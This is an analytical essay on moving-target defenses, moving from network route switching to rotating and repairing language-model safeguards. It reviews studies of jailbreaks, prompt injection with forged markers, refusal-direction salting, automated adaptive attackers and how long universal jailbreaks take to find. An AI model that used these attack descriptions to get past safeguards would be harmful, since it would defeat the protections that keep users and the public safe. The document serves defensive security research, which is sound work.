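*MTD-Playground*, released in July 2026, is meant to make tests of moving-target defenses comparable. Its small test network has a public web server, an internal application server, a database, an ordinary user's machine and four centrally controlled switches. In three set-ups, the defense changes the traffic routes between these machines every 10, 20 or 30 seconds, and in a fourth the routes stay fixed. The attacker knows that the network uses some kind of moving-target defense but doesn't know the network's layout, its current routes or when they will change.

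The attacker wants to steal data from the database and can get in three ways: by exploiting a flaw to run code on the web server, by using request forgery to make the web server contact internal machines, or by logging in with stolen credentials.

| Reported result | Fixed routes | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, running code | 100% | 54% | 36% | 4% |
| Success, request forgery | 100% | 73% | 60% | 20% |
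| Success, stolen credentials | 100% | 64% | 49% | 16% |
| Time to finish, running code | 63 s | 90 s | 109 s | 311 s |
| Delay from outside to web server | 5.2 ms | 7.3 ms | 7.9 ms | 9.1 ms |
| Data rate, application to database | 13.9 Gbit/s | 18.2 Gbit/s | 17.3 Gbit/s | 16.5 Gbit/s |
| Controller's processor use | 7.6% | 11.2% | 12.7% | 14.9% |

*MTD-Playground* calculates the success rates with a formula rather than by counting attacks. It assumes that the attacker needs 3 seconds to scan and 5 to exploit, so if the route changes every T seconds, the attacker finishes before the next change with probability (T − 8)/T. When T is 10 seconds, this is 20 percent. The code-running attack has to succeed at two such stages, so its success rate is 4 percent. Request forgery has a higher success rate because it skips one of the scans.

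The result depends largely on the assumed times for scanning and exploitation. If scanning takes 2 seconds and exploitation 3, the code-running attack succeeds 25 percent of the time at the 10-second interval. If they take 3 and 8 seconds, it never succeeds at that interval. On the test network, scans took about 20 seconds per route while the defense was running. With that figure in the formula, even the slowest schedule would look strong, because the attack would always fail at 10 and 20 seconds and succeed about 3 percent of the time at 30.

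A low success rate also doesn't keep out an attacker who tries again. By the paper's estimate, the code-running attack takes about five minutes at the 10-second interval, compared with one minute on fixed routes. Changing the routes doesn't remove an intruder who has already compromised a server.

The service-quality figures also need care. To the last printed digit, the increases in processor use at 20 and 10 seconds are 1.4 and 2 times the increase at 30 seconds, and the increases in memory use have equally neat ratios of 1.2 and 1.6. Separate measurements would rarely produce such neat ratios, so the figures for the two shorter intervals appear to be scaled from the 30-second ones. The higher data rates are also unlikely to come from switching. *MTD-Playground* attributes them to more direct routes, but a fixed network could use those routes too, and the paper's table lists the same number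 of hops with and without the defense.

*MTD-Playground* combines its results into a ratio of attacker disruption to operating overhead. For the code-running attack, the ratio is 3.76 at a 10-second interval and 2.89 at 30 seconds. The calculation uses the same overhead, 1.049, for every interval, although processor use and delays rise as the interval shortens. Recalculating from the reported figures gives an overhead of about 1.23 at 10 seconds, which lowers that ratio to 3.2. The 10-second schedule still ranks first, but its lead over the 30-second one falls from 30 percent to 11 percent. The ratio leaves out success rates, and three of its seven disruption measures are for variability in network response times.

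The choice of three attacks is a strength because it shows that one schedule can give quite different protection against different routes to the same database. Experiments that launch real exploits and count the outcomes provide more useful evidence on the switching interval. Okhravi and colleagues ran 300 such trials for each of their set-ups.

### Signs of a bad schedule

The best interval in *MTD-Playground* was also the shortest one tested, so an even shorter one might do better. An interval at the edge of the allowed range always calls for a second calculation with a wider range. If the best interval rises with the upper limit, as it did for Li and colleagues on the web application, the optimal policy in the model is never to switch, and the defender should check the switching cost and attack time before adopting the schedule. If it falls with the lower limit, switches may be too slow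 to stop the attack, or the model may have left out part of their cost.

Another check is to compare switching costs with attack losses. Under the best schedule, the two are about equal when attacks are memoryless and each switch costs little. In the earlier example they were 14 and 16 per hour. If each switch actually cost 200 instead of 50, the same schedule would have switching costs of 56 per hour against losses of 16, a clear sign that the interval is too short. This check doesn't work for attacks that take a regular amount of time, since good timing can prevent nearly all of those losses.

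A schedule can also become predictable without anyone planning it. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, study power grids that change the electrical properties of their lines to expose false sensor readings. Most existing methods calculate a single best change for each operating condition, so similar conditions can produce nearly the same settings again, and an attacker can learn them. Xiao and Weng train a model to generate many good alternatives for the operator to switch among. They cite earlier work suggesting that hourly changes may be practical, given how long attackers need to learn new settings, but that holds only if the settings are new. A defender can test for predictability by trying to predict the next configuration from the log of past ones, the time of day and the load on the system. If the predictions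 are more accurate than the defender's intended probabilities should allow, an attacker can also predict the configuration better than intended.

The most direct way to test whether switching slows attackers down is to hire testers to attack the system with and without it and compare the average times to a first break. If break times vary as much as exponentially distributed ones, detecting a doubling of the average at two standard errors requires about 17 attacks under each condition, and detecting a 25 percent increase requires about 160. If switching causes no delay, the attack may be memoryless or may survive the switch. To tell these apart, the testers can keep whatever they learned before a switch and attack again. If the second break comes much faster than the first, the switch does not fully reset the attacker's progress, and switching more often will add overhead without fixing the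 problem.

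## What switching means for a language model's safeguards

A deployed language model usually has several layers of protection, together called its safeguard stack. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and filters may check users' prompts and the model's answers. A prompt that gets past these layers is called a jailbreak. In the terms of the game models, one complete set of layers is a configuration, any change to it is a switch, and the attack time is how long an attacker needs to find a jailbreak that works on the current configuration.

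The comparison with computer networks has limits. An intruder who controls a server loses that control when the defender reinstalls it, but someone with a jailbreak has only a piece of text. A switch therefore sets the attacker back only if the text stops working. Switching also can't take back harmful instructions the model has already given. A jailbreak is easy to share, so one person's success can help thousands of others.

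### What can change, and at what cost

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, groups defenses by whether they act on the input, in the system prompt, through fine-tuning, during text generation, or on the output. A defender can change something at each of these points.

| Part | When a change can take effect | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation) | Next request | Testing, inconsistent answers |
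| Decoding settings (how the model picks each next word) | Next request | Inconsistent or worse answers |
| Classifier threshold | Next request | More wrongly refused requests or more missed attacks |
| Written policy that a classifier applies | Next request if the classifier reads the policy each time, otherwise after retraining | Drafting, testing |
| Classifier weights | After retraining | Examples of attacks, computing, testing |
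| Refusal training | After fine-tuning the model | Computing, data, testing all the model's abilities again |
| The model itself | When a replacement is ready | Training or renting another model, changed behaviour for every user |

Xu and colleagues find that fine-tuning adds almost no overhead to each request, but each model must be fine-tuned separately, which takes computing, expertise and data. Defenses that avoid fine-tuning often need extra model calls for every request. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) puts the delay from a filter at 30 to 100 milliseconds per input for a small model and 100 to 500 milliseconds for a large one.

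Changing a filter also changes which harmless requests the system refuses. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, compared three open-source filters on 15 attacks and 20 harmless inputs. Meta's Prompt Guard missed four attacks and ProtectAI's filter missed one, and neither flagged a harmless input. Deepset's filter caught every attack but flagged six harmless inputs.

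Rotating among these filters would be a mistake. Only Prompt Guard missed a certain disguised attack, so a defender who picked a filter at random for each request would let that attack through one time in three. An attacker who kept resending it would need three tries on average to succeed. Using ProtectAI's filter for every request would always stop it.

Each new configuration also needs testing, and 20 harmless requests are too few. A filter that refuses none of them could still refuse up to 14 percent of harmless requests, at the 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a defender needs about 3,000 harmless test requests with no refusals. A defender who rotates among a few configurations needs to do this testing only once for each, but one who keeps inventing new configurations must repeat it every time.

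Results for one model may not apply to another. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested defenses on two recent small models and found that the effects depended heavily on the model and the attack. Some defenses greatly increased wrong refusals and delays or made answers less useful. Mia and colleagues also argue that a defense should get credit only for what it adds to the model's own refusal training. Several experiments with switching look weaker by that standard.

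### Choosing at random for each request

*Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) was an early attempt to apply moving-target defense to chatbots. Its system sent every question to eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and several versions of Llama 2. It scored each answer for quality and toxicity, discarded refusals and low-scoring answers, and picked one of the rest at random.

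The most successful of the four jailbreaks tested worked on three of the eight chatbots, while the combined system gave no harmful answers and no refusals. Across all four jailbreaks, 5 of the chatbots' 32 answers were harmful, so picking at random without a filter would have produced a harmful answer about 16 percent of the time. The improvement therefore seems to come from the filter. Once it has removed the harmful answers, always returning the highest-scoring remaining answer would be just as safe as picking one at random.

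Discarding refusals is also risky. If seven chatbots refuse a harmful request and the eighth complies, the harmful answer is the only candidate left, and only the toxicity check can stop it. The evaluation used ready-made attacks that nobody had adapted to the system. The system also had to generate eight answers to deliver one.

A year later, Chen, Guo and Yan (2024), in *FlexLLM*, randomised the decoding settings of a single model. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the decoding settings determine how far the choice can depart from the most likely words. FlexLLM tests combinations of settings in advance, weights some more heavily than others, and draws one at random for each request. It also varies the wording of the system prompt. The published procedure has 3,990 combinations to test. Testing each one on all 520 prompts in AdvBench, the set of harmful requests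 it uses, requires about two million answers per model.

The researchers replayed four kinds of ready-made jailbreak against five models, each with about 7 billion parameters. They compared FlexLLM against one fixed setting and against settings drawn at random with equal probability. The table shows success rates averaged over the four attacks.

| Model | One fixed setting | Random settings | FlexLLM |
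|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 50.5% | 49% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna | 11.5% | 13% | 2.5% |
| Falcon | 10.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Guanaco | 5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Random settings did about as well as a fixed one on every model except Falcon, so most of FlexLLM's advantage must come from how it selects settings and system prompts. A defender who found the safest combination and never changed it might do as well or better, but the comparison doesn't include that option.

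Other parts of the study are hard to interpret. Chen, Guo and Yan report that FlexLLM reduced attack success from as much as 74 percent to 0, but the 74 percent was measured under a different defense that made the model easier to attack than it was with no defense, when the rate was 10 percent. FlexLLM's own attack success rate is 0 percent in one table and 32 percent in another, for the same attack on the same model. The published algorithm also gives less weight to settings that produced refusals, although refusing is the right response to a jailbreak.

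The FlexLLM paper reports a 0 percent success rate for an attacker who knows how FlexLLM chooses its settings, but the test used Llama 2 and two attacks that also scored 0 percent with no defense. The paper acknowledges that changing the settings could make the model's behaviour less consistent for users.

*SmoothLLM*, another early defense, relies on the randomness itself for protection. It makes several copies of each prompt, changes some characters at random in each copy, and combines the model's responses. Machine-generated jailbreaks often stop working after small changes like these, and the method cut their success rate to below 1 percent on several popular models. A few changed characters are less likely to stop a jailbreak written in ordinary prose.

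### How many old attacks survive a switch

Replacing the whole model is the most drastic switch, but many jailbreaks still work afterward. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier results in which more than 45 percent of jailbreaks made on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, also worked on Claude-1 and GPT-4, and more than 85 percent on GPT-3.5. All of these models date from 2023, so the rates may differ today.

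A smaller change can do more if it targets what the attack relies on. Many companies build services on the same few models, so an attacker can prepare jailbreaks once and reuse them across those services. In *Locking it down*, Vörös (2025) compares this to cracking passwords with precomputed tables. Websites defeat such tables by adding a different random value, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it. Vörös, a researcher at the security company Sophos, proposes similarly "salting" each copy of a language model.

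The method builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues about how models refuse. Inside the model, long lists of numbers represent the text it is processing. Harmful and harmless requests produce different numbers on average, and the difference between the averages gives a "refusal direction". Some jailbreaks work by making a harmful request look harmless along this direction. Salting works as follows:

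1. Calculate the refusal direction of the original model.
2. Fine-tune the model on a mixture of ordinary conversations and harmful requests that it should refuse.
3. During fine-tuning, penalise the model whenever its response to a harmful request still lines up with the old direction.

The salted model still refuses, but its internal process for refusing is different. Vörös tested it with 300 jailbreaks per model. These were all of one machine-generated type, and all had worked against the original model. The table shows these results beside those for changing the whole model.

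| Change | Jailbreaks that still worked |
|---|---|
| From open models to GPT-3.5 | Over 85% |
| From open models to Claude-1 and GPT-4 | Over 45% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning or a new system prompt (Llama-2-7B) | About 40–60% |
| Salting (Llama-2-7B) | 2.75% |
| Salting (Vicuna-7B) | 1.35% |

Salting did not noticeably change either model's score on a standard test of general knowledge. A new system prompt is the easiest of these changes for a service provider to make, but it left around half of the jailbreaks working.

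Even a low survival rate may not be enough protection, because an attacker can try a whole collection of jailbreaks. At 2.75 percent, about 8 of the 300 jailbreaks still work on the salted Llama model. The attacker has lost almost all access to harmful answers if each of the eight works for only one request, but very little if even one of them works for any request.

Vörös didn't build new jailbreaks against a salted model. The salted model presumably has a new refusal direction, which the same attack method might find as quickly as it found the old one. In that case, salting would fully reset attackers who rely on ready-made jailbreaks but wouldn't increase the attack time. Switching salts repeatedly would also require each new salt to break the attacks made against earlier ones, which the experiment didn't test because it used only one salt per model.

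Salting is most useful when attackers can study a public copy of the model but not the salted version, because they can't prepare attacks in advance on their own copy of it. A company that offers a closed model gains less, because its attackers already have to develop attacks by sending prompts to the live service.

### Random markers against prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Developers often put markers around outside material and tell the model to ignore instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can insert a fake closing one, so that the text after it looks like a genuine instruction.

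Wang and colleagues choose the markers at random for each request from a list of 84 pairs. If an attacker knows the whole list of n pairs and guesses one, the chance of success is

**1/n + (1 − 1/n) · p,**

where p is the chance that the attack works even with the wrong marker. The formula assumes that a correct guess always works. With 84 pairs and p at 5 percent, the result is about 6.1 percent. An unlimited supply of markers would lower it only to 5 percent, because randomising doesn't affect attacks that ignore the markers.

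In their main test, Wang and colleagues used 1,200 ready-made attack texts of 12 kinds, trying each five times per model. The attacks succeeded 1.8 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9 percent on GPT-4, 4.3 percent on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2 percent on Llama 3.3. Choosing the markers took only 0.06 milliseconds per request. But the test did not compare random markers with fixed markers or no markers, so it can't show how much the randomness helped. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 with the same list of markers, five wordings of the accompanying instructions gave success rates from 21 to 95 percent.

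A low success rate per attempt also protects less if the attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 55 attempts on average to succeed on GPT-3.5 and about 12 on Llama 3.3. The defense already changes its markers as often as it can, once per request, so only limiting attempts or lowering the chance of success per attempt would slow this attacker further.

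A fixed list is also weak because a marker the model reveals once can appear again later. Dorzhiev and Liu therefore generate a new pair for every request. One of their attacks asks the model to repeat its markers, and it worked every time with both methods. With new markers for each request, though, the stolen pair is already out of date, so the attacker's knowledge of the markers is fully reset.

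The new markers also made some attacks less successful. On Llama 3.3, one disguised attack succeeded 38 times in 100 attempts, down from 88. On the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it succeeded 38 times, down from 45, which could be chance. Unpredictability probably doesn't explain the improvement on Llama, because the attack texts were fixed in advance and no marker leaked in these trials. The new markers all had the same long, clearly labelled format, and Wang and colleagues had already found that such markers work better. A fairer test would compare new markers with a fixed marker in that format.

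*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) separates the effect of secrecy from the effect of format. It studies attacks that imitate trusted data instead of giving instructions. The defense adds a random six-character label to the names of data fields and the identifiers of web page elements. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, against attackers with no label, a wrong label or the correct one.

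| Material | No defense | No label | Wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 31–43% | 0–3% | 0–1.5% | 0–3% |
| Web pages | 33–100% | 0% | 0% | 60–100% |

For web pages, protection depended entirely on keeping the label secret. Changing the label makes any label from an earlier request wrong, so the attacker has to guess again. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser uses random identifiers of this kind. For structured data, the attack failed even when the attacker knew the label, so changing it often would add little. With structured data, the defense also lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on ordinary questions from 81 to 74 percent, but accuracy changed by less than one point for the GPT and Gemini models.

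A marker that doesn't need to be secret would remove the need to switch. *LTBD* (2026) trains special markers whose meaning lies in the model's internal representation of them, so typing out a copy doesn't have the same effect. The evaluation assumed an attacker who knew all four markers and how the system used them. Forging them gave almost no advantage over an ordinary injection. However, training included the same five forgery patterns as the evaluation, so a new pattern might work better.

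### Updating after an attack succeeds

Some recent defenses change only after they detect a successful attack. In Hu and Hooi's *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the system starts with an empty list of rules and adds to it as follows:

1. A language model labels each incoming request as harmless or as a type of attack.
2. The system looks up at most two rules for that type and uses them to decide whether to answer, refuse or give a limited answer.
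3. A judge, which is also a language model, rates how harmful the answer is on a scale from 1 to 10.
4. If the rating is 7 or more, the system writes a new rule that describes the method of attack and not its topic.

One rule can block the same trick when someone uses it for a different harmful purpose. Adding a rule requires no retraining, so the defense can switch within one request. Hu and Hooi count about three model calls per request, excluding the judge, which also has to read every answer.

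Adding rules differs from rotating among configurations because rotation eventually brings back each old configuration and its weaknesses, whereas an added rule normally stays in place. Hu and Hooi report that attacks succeed less often as the list of rules grows, with no increase in wrong refusals. They also report that the defense held up against an attack that combined several methods to avoid triggering the rules.

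The system can learn only from attacks it detects. If the first step labels a jailbreak as harmless, the system never writes a rule for it, even if the judge rates the answer as harmful. The judge also runs on the same model as the rest of the system, so an attack that gets past one part may get past the others. For a similar reason, Evans and colleagues wanted keys to change on a timer as well as in response to events. For a language model, the equivalent would be regular testing by people or programs that look for jailbreaks the judge misses.

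*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses failures to retrain a separate guard model. When a small classifier marks a request as unsafe, the guard summarizes the request and adds instructions on what to refuse. The main model answers from this summary and the instructions, and another model scores the answers. *EvoDefense* then trains the guard on pairs of good and bad instructions. The guard has 4 billion parameters and takes much less compute to retrain than the model it protects.

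Li, Hou and colleagues trained the guard on attacks made by two methods against one model, Qwen-7B, and then replayed attacks prepared for undefended models. On Qwen-7B, the success rates of five attack methods fell from 40–59 percent to 8 percent or less, even though the guard had not been trained on three of them. For one of the two training methods, the rate fell from 43.4 to 6.2 percent on Llama-3-8B and from 29.4 to 8.4 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. What the guard learned therefore carried over to new methods and new models. But the guard was frozen during these tests, so the results show the effect of one completed update, not whether repeated updates can keep up with attackers.

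### Attackers who make new jailbreaks

Replaying old jailbreaks after a switch can show that the switch breaks them, but not that it slows attackers in making new ones. Testing that requires comparing how long attackers take to find a working jailbreak with and without the switch. None of the experiments on salting, decoding settings or random markers included this comparison. The tests with known and unknown labels come closest, because they show that the attacker must learn a new secret after every change, but they don't measure how long that takes.

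Tests that use a fixed set of attacks can greatly understate how far an adaptive attacker can get. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to invent attacks, study the responses and improve its approach over hundreds of rounds. The attacking model tried more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups, and every defense that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets they were supposed to protect within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed them all, but took longer.

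The only defense that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks was ordinary program code that checked each answer before it reached the user. Code can do this reliably when it is given the exact secrets to look for. Harmful advice can take too many forms to list, so a filter for it has to rely on judgement and can make mistakes that attackers learn to exploit.

Researchers could make the missing comparison by running the same kind of automated attacker from scratch against an original model and a salted one. If the attacker needed about as many rounds to succeed against each, salting would protect only against jailbreaks that attackers already had.

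## How often a safeguard stack would have to change

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has nearly made this comparison with human experts. It attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI strengthened them after each one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. A universal jailbreak works on many harmful requests without being rewritten for each one. OpenAI doesn't give a time for each round, so the repairs may have slowed the testers somewhat.

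### How long a jailbreak takes to find

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. Breaking the first model's safeguards took an expert 10 minutes using a weakness already public, while breaking the second's took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. In 2026, its testers needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder.

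FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the cost in dollars instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

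| Safeguards tested | Attacker | Time or cost to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model, biological misuse | Institute's experts | 10 minutes |
| Leading model released six months later, biological misuse | Institute's experts | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | Institute's experts | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 before release, cyber misuse | Institute's experts with inside information | Often within hours |
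| Grok 4.5, all areas | Automated toolkit | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Automated toolkit | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Automated toolkit | None found, estimated at over $14,000 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, resisted the toolkit, although the institute's experts had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours. Unlike real attackers, the experts could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of its safety monitor, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. FAR.AI assumed an attacker with little skill for its figures, and it reports that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

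The dollar figures are also approximate. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found can mislead, because many may be small variants of one another. It therefore also estimates the cost of finding the first jailbreak. Its automated judge missed 21 of 85 Gemini answers that people had marked as harmful, which could make Gemini look harder to break than it is.

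Automated search hasn't yet replaced experts. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Under the best jailbreak it found, the model initially solved 10 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the safeguards on, compared with about 83 percent without them. After further repairs, the model solved none under that jailbreak. The institute's jailbreaks, by contrast, appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

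Newer models resist more attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were an independent draw from those tests, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to succeed once, instead of 2.4. But Davies, a researcher at the institute, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks become more sophisticated as defenses get stronger.

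### How long a repair takes

Published repair times run from one day to several weeks, and none of them cleanly measures the repair of a single jailbreak.

The fastest fix was for two flaws that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed them within one business day. The flaws let an attacker take over a user's session, but they were partly ordinary software errors, which are generally easier to patch than jailbreaks. Work on biological misuse took longer. From May to August 2025, OpenAI and the UK institute met about once a week to discuss new findings. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and some of the fixes required more classifier training.

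A slower case involved Claude Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and on June 12, 2026 the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access. Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Those 18 days included a government review, so the repair itself may have been quicker. For GPT-5.6, four private testing companies started work on June 3, and OpenAI had dealt with all their findings by the launch on July 9, so each of those repairs took at most 36 days.

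Repairs alone can't keep a persistent expert out if finding a jailbreak takes hours and repairing it takes days. Suppose an expert finds a jailbreak in 7 hours and it is repaired a week later. An expert who starts again after every repair has a working jailbreak 96 percent of the time.

### Why the cost per hour no longer applies

In the one-timer formula, the defender's loss grows with every hour the attacker stays in control. That doesn't fit an attacker who wants a single set of dangerous instructions, because switching can't take back an answer the model has already given. For that attacker, the time to the first break matters, so the first-break formula applies.

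Some misuse does need lasting access. A long cyberattack can require hundreds of separate steps by the model, and the safeguards can intervene at each one. If they have only a 1 percent chance of stopping each step, a 200-step attack finishes 13 percent of the time. Changing the safeguards partway through could also stop such an attack. For these attackers, how long a jailbreak keeps working matters as well as how long it takes to find.

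### Intervals for a fast, a middling and a slow attack

The intervals below rest on four assumptions:

- Finding a jailbreak takes three memoryless stages of equal average length, as in the earlier network example.
- Every switch sends the attacker back to the start.
- The attacker works without breaks, as an automated one can.
- The new configuration is exactly as hard to break as the old one.

The fast attack takes 10 minutes and the medium one 7 hours, as in the institute's two tests, where the second model took roughly forty times as much expert effort as the first. There is no published measurement for a slow attack, so the 280-hour figure assumes another improvement of about the same size.

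| Attack | Average time without switching | Interval that doubles it | Interval that multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Middling | 7 hours | 4.3 hours | 76 minutes |
| Slow | 280 hours | 7 days | 2 days |

To double the delay, the defender has to switch after about 60 percent of the average attack time, and to increase it tenfold, after about 18 percent. Switching less often achieves very little. A daily switch delays the 7-hour attack by less than a minute on average, because the attacker almost always finishes within the day.

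The assumption of a full reset favors the defender. OpenAI notes that its outside testers bring knowledge from earlier launches to each new model. As in the network example, switching loses most of its delaying effect if the attacker keeps even the results of the first stage.

The assumption that attacks proceed in stages may also fail. A program that tries random combinations of known techniques without learning from its failures is close to memoryless, so switching would hardly delay it.

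### A hundred attackers at once

A public chatbot faces many attackers, and the first to succeed can post the jailbreak for everyone else. Switching therefore helps much less than it would against a single attacker. In the three-stage attack that takes 24 hours on average, switching every 2 hours raises that average to 925 hours for a single attacker. With 100 independent attackers, it delays the first success only from about 3 hours to about 10.

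Without switching, 100 attackers are only about eight times as fast as one, because even the luckiest has to get through all three stages. With a switch every 2 hours, an attacker has to finish unusually quickly, and a single attacker has about a 0.2 percent chance of doing so in any one interval. A hundred attackers have a 19 percent chance between them, so the average wait is almost a hundred times shorter than for one.

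To make the first of 100 attackers take ten times as long to break in, the defender would have to switch every 18 minutes against the middling attack or every 12 hours against the slow one. Even a tenfold delay may not be worth much. With the middling attack, it would move the first break-in from about 55 minutes to about 9 hours. Keeping all 100 attackers out for 30 days on average would require a full reset every 2 minutes against the middling attack or every 8.5 hours against the slow one.

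These figures assume that the attackers work separately until one succeeds. If they share partial results, a switch has to invalidate what the whole group has learned, and the delay will be even shorter.

### Attacks that survive the change

Once an attacker has a jailbreak, the next question is how long it keeps working. Suppose it survives each change with probability q, independently of earlier changes. Counting the interval in which the attacker finds it, the jailbreak works for an average of

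**1 / (1 − q) intervals.**

At q = 0.8 this is five intervals, so a jailbreak found just after a weekly change works for about five weeks. At q = 0.5, roughly the survival rate Vörös found for a new system prompt, it works for about two weeks. At the 2.75 percent measured for salting, it rarely works beyond the first week.

Figures in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) give a rough idea of q for whole new releases. Hall's organisation, 0DIN, pays researchers for jailbreaks and tests its collection on each new model. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. If every jailbreak that worked on a later model had also worked on the one before, q would be 70 percent for the first change and 12 percent for the second. The true rates could differ, because the collection may have grown between tests and the suspension of Fable 5 cut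 the last test short.

Using the average of q can also underestimate how long jailbreaks last. Suppose half of all jailbreaks survive each change with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The first half last ten intervals on average and the second half about 1.1, so the average lifetime is about 5.6 intervals. Using the average q of 0.5 would give only two. After a few changes, nearly all the jailbreaks that still work are from the first half, and another change of the same kind will stop few of them.

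Switching more often also helps less if each change is smaller. If each weekly change leaves 80 percent of jailbreaks working, a jailbreak lasts 5 weeks on average. Splitting that change into two half-sized changes per week, each of which leaves about 89 percent working, shortens the average only to 4.7 weeks. Two full-sized changes per week would shorten it to 2.5 weeks.

Even at the survival rate measured for salting, a collection of 130 jailbreaks would have a 97 percent chance of containing at least one that still works after a change, if each survives independently of the others.

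### Changing on a timer or after a detection

A timer changes the safeguards whether or not anyone has broken them, while a detection-based defense changes them after someone finds a working attack. Suppose an attacker finds a jailbreak at a random moment between two timed changes. On average, it works for half an interval before the next change and, if it survives each change with probability q, for another q/(1 − q) intervals after that. With a detection-based defense, it works until the developer has noticed it and built a fix, assuming that the fix works.

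| Defense | Average time the jailbreak works |
|---|---|
| Weekly change, 80% of jailbreaks survive | 31.5 days |
| Daily change, 80% survive | 4.5 days |
| Weekly change, 2.75% survive | 3.7 days |
| Detection after 3 days, repair in 7 more | 10 days |
| Detection after 3 days, repair in 1 more | 4 days |

A targeted repair usually beats a weekly timer if most jailbreaks survive each timed change, but the timer does better than a slow repair if each change breaks almost all jailbreaks. Anthropic's repair for Fable 5 was highly targeted, since it trained the new classifier on the behaviour Amazon had reported.

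The comparison changes if some jailbreaks go unnoticed. Suppose the developer never detects one in five, and these keep working for 90 days, until the next model release. The average time a jailbreak works under the 10-day repair process then rises to 26 days, and undetected jailbreaks account for 18 of them. Faster repairs would only reduce the other 8 days, so the developer would gain more from better detection, or from adding occasional timed changes to stop jailbreaks the monitors miss.

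Detection is hardest for models that act on a user's behalf. Mia and colleagues found that a defense can block a harmful final answer while the model's planning, memory or use of tools remains unsafe. A monitor that reads only final answers would record such an attack as stopped even though part of it had succeeded.

Outside reports also need checking. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a researcher claimed to have broken its safeguards. Kovacs reports that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. If a developer changed its safeguards after every such claim, anyone could cause disruption by posting one on social media.

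### Rapid response and its successors

Research on fast repairs took shape with *Rapid Response* (2024), by Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, New York University and the research programme MATS. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after seeing it, instead of trying to build a defense that withstands every attack. Their benchmark includes six kinds of attack. It gives a defense a few successful examples of each, then tests the defense on new attempts, including altered versions like those a real attacker might try next.

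Peng and colleagues compared five defense methods that each use a language model to write many similar jailbreaks from the few examples, a step they call proliferation. Most of the methods improved as they saw more examples. The strongest method gained the most from additional proliferation, so a developer with one reported jailbreak can use computing power in place of further reports. In the survival formula, proliferation lowers q for variants of a known attack. But because the benchmark provides the first examples, it leaves out the time it takes to notice an attack in real traffic.

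Developers now do much of this routinely. OpenAI has a rapid response team that reproduces reported jailbreaks, repairs the safeguards and tests them again. The company also planned to run automated attacks on GPT-5.6 continuously after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes retesting that model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Retesting helps keep old weaknesses from returning, as they can when safeguards are rotated. The self-updating systems of Hu and Hooi and of Li, Hou and colleagues automate parts of this process.

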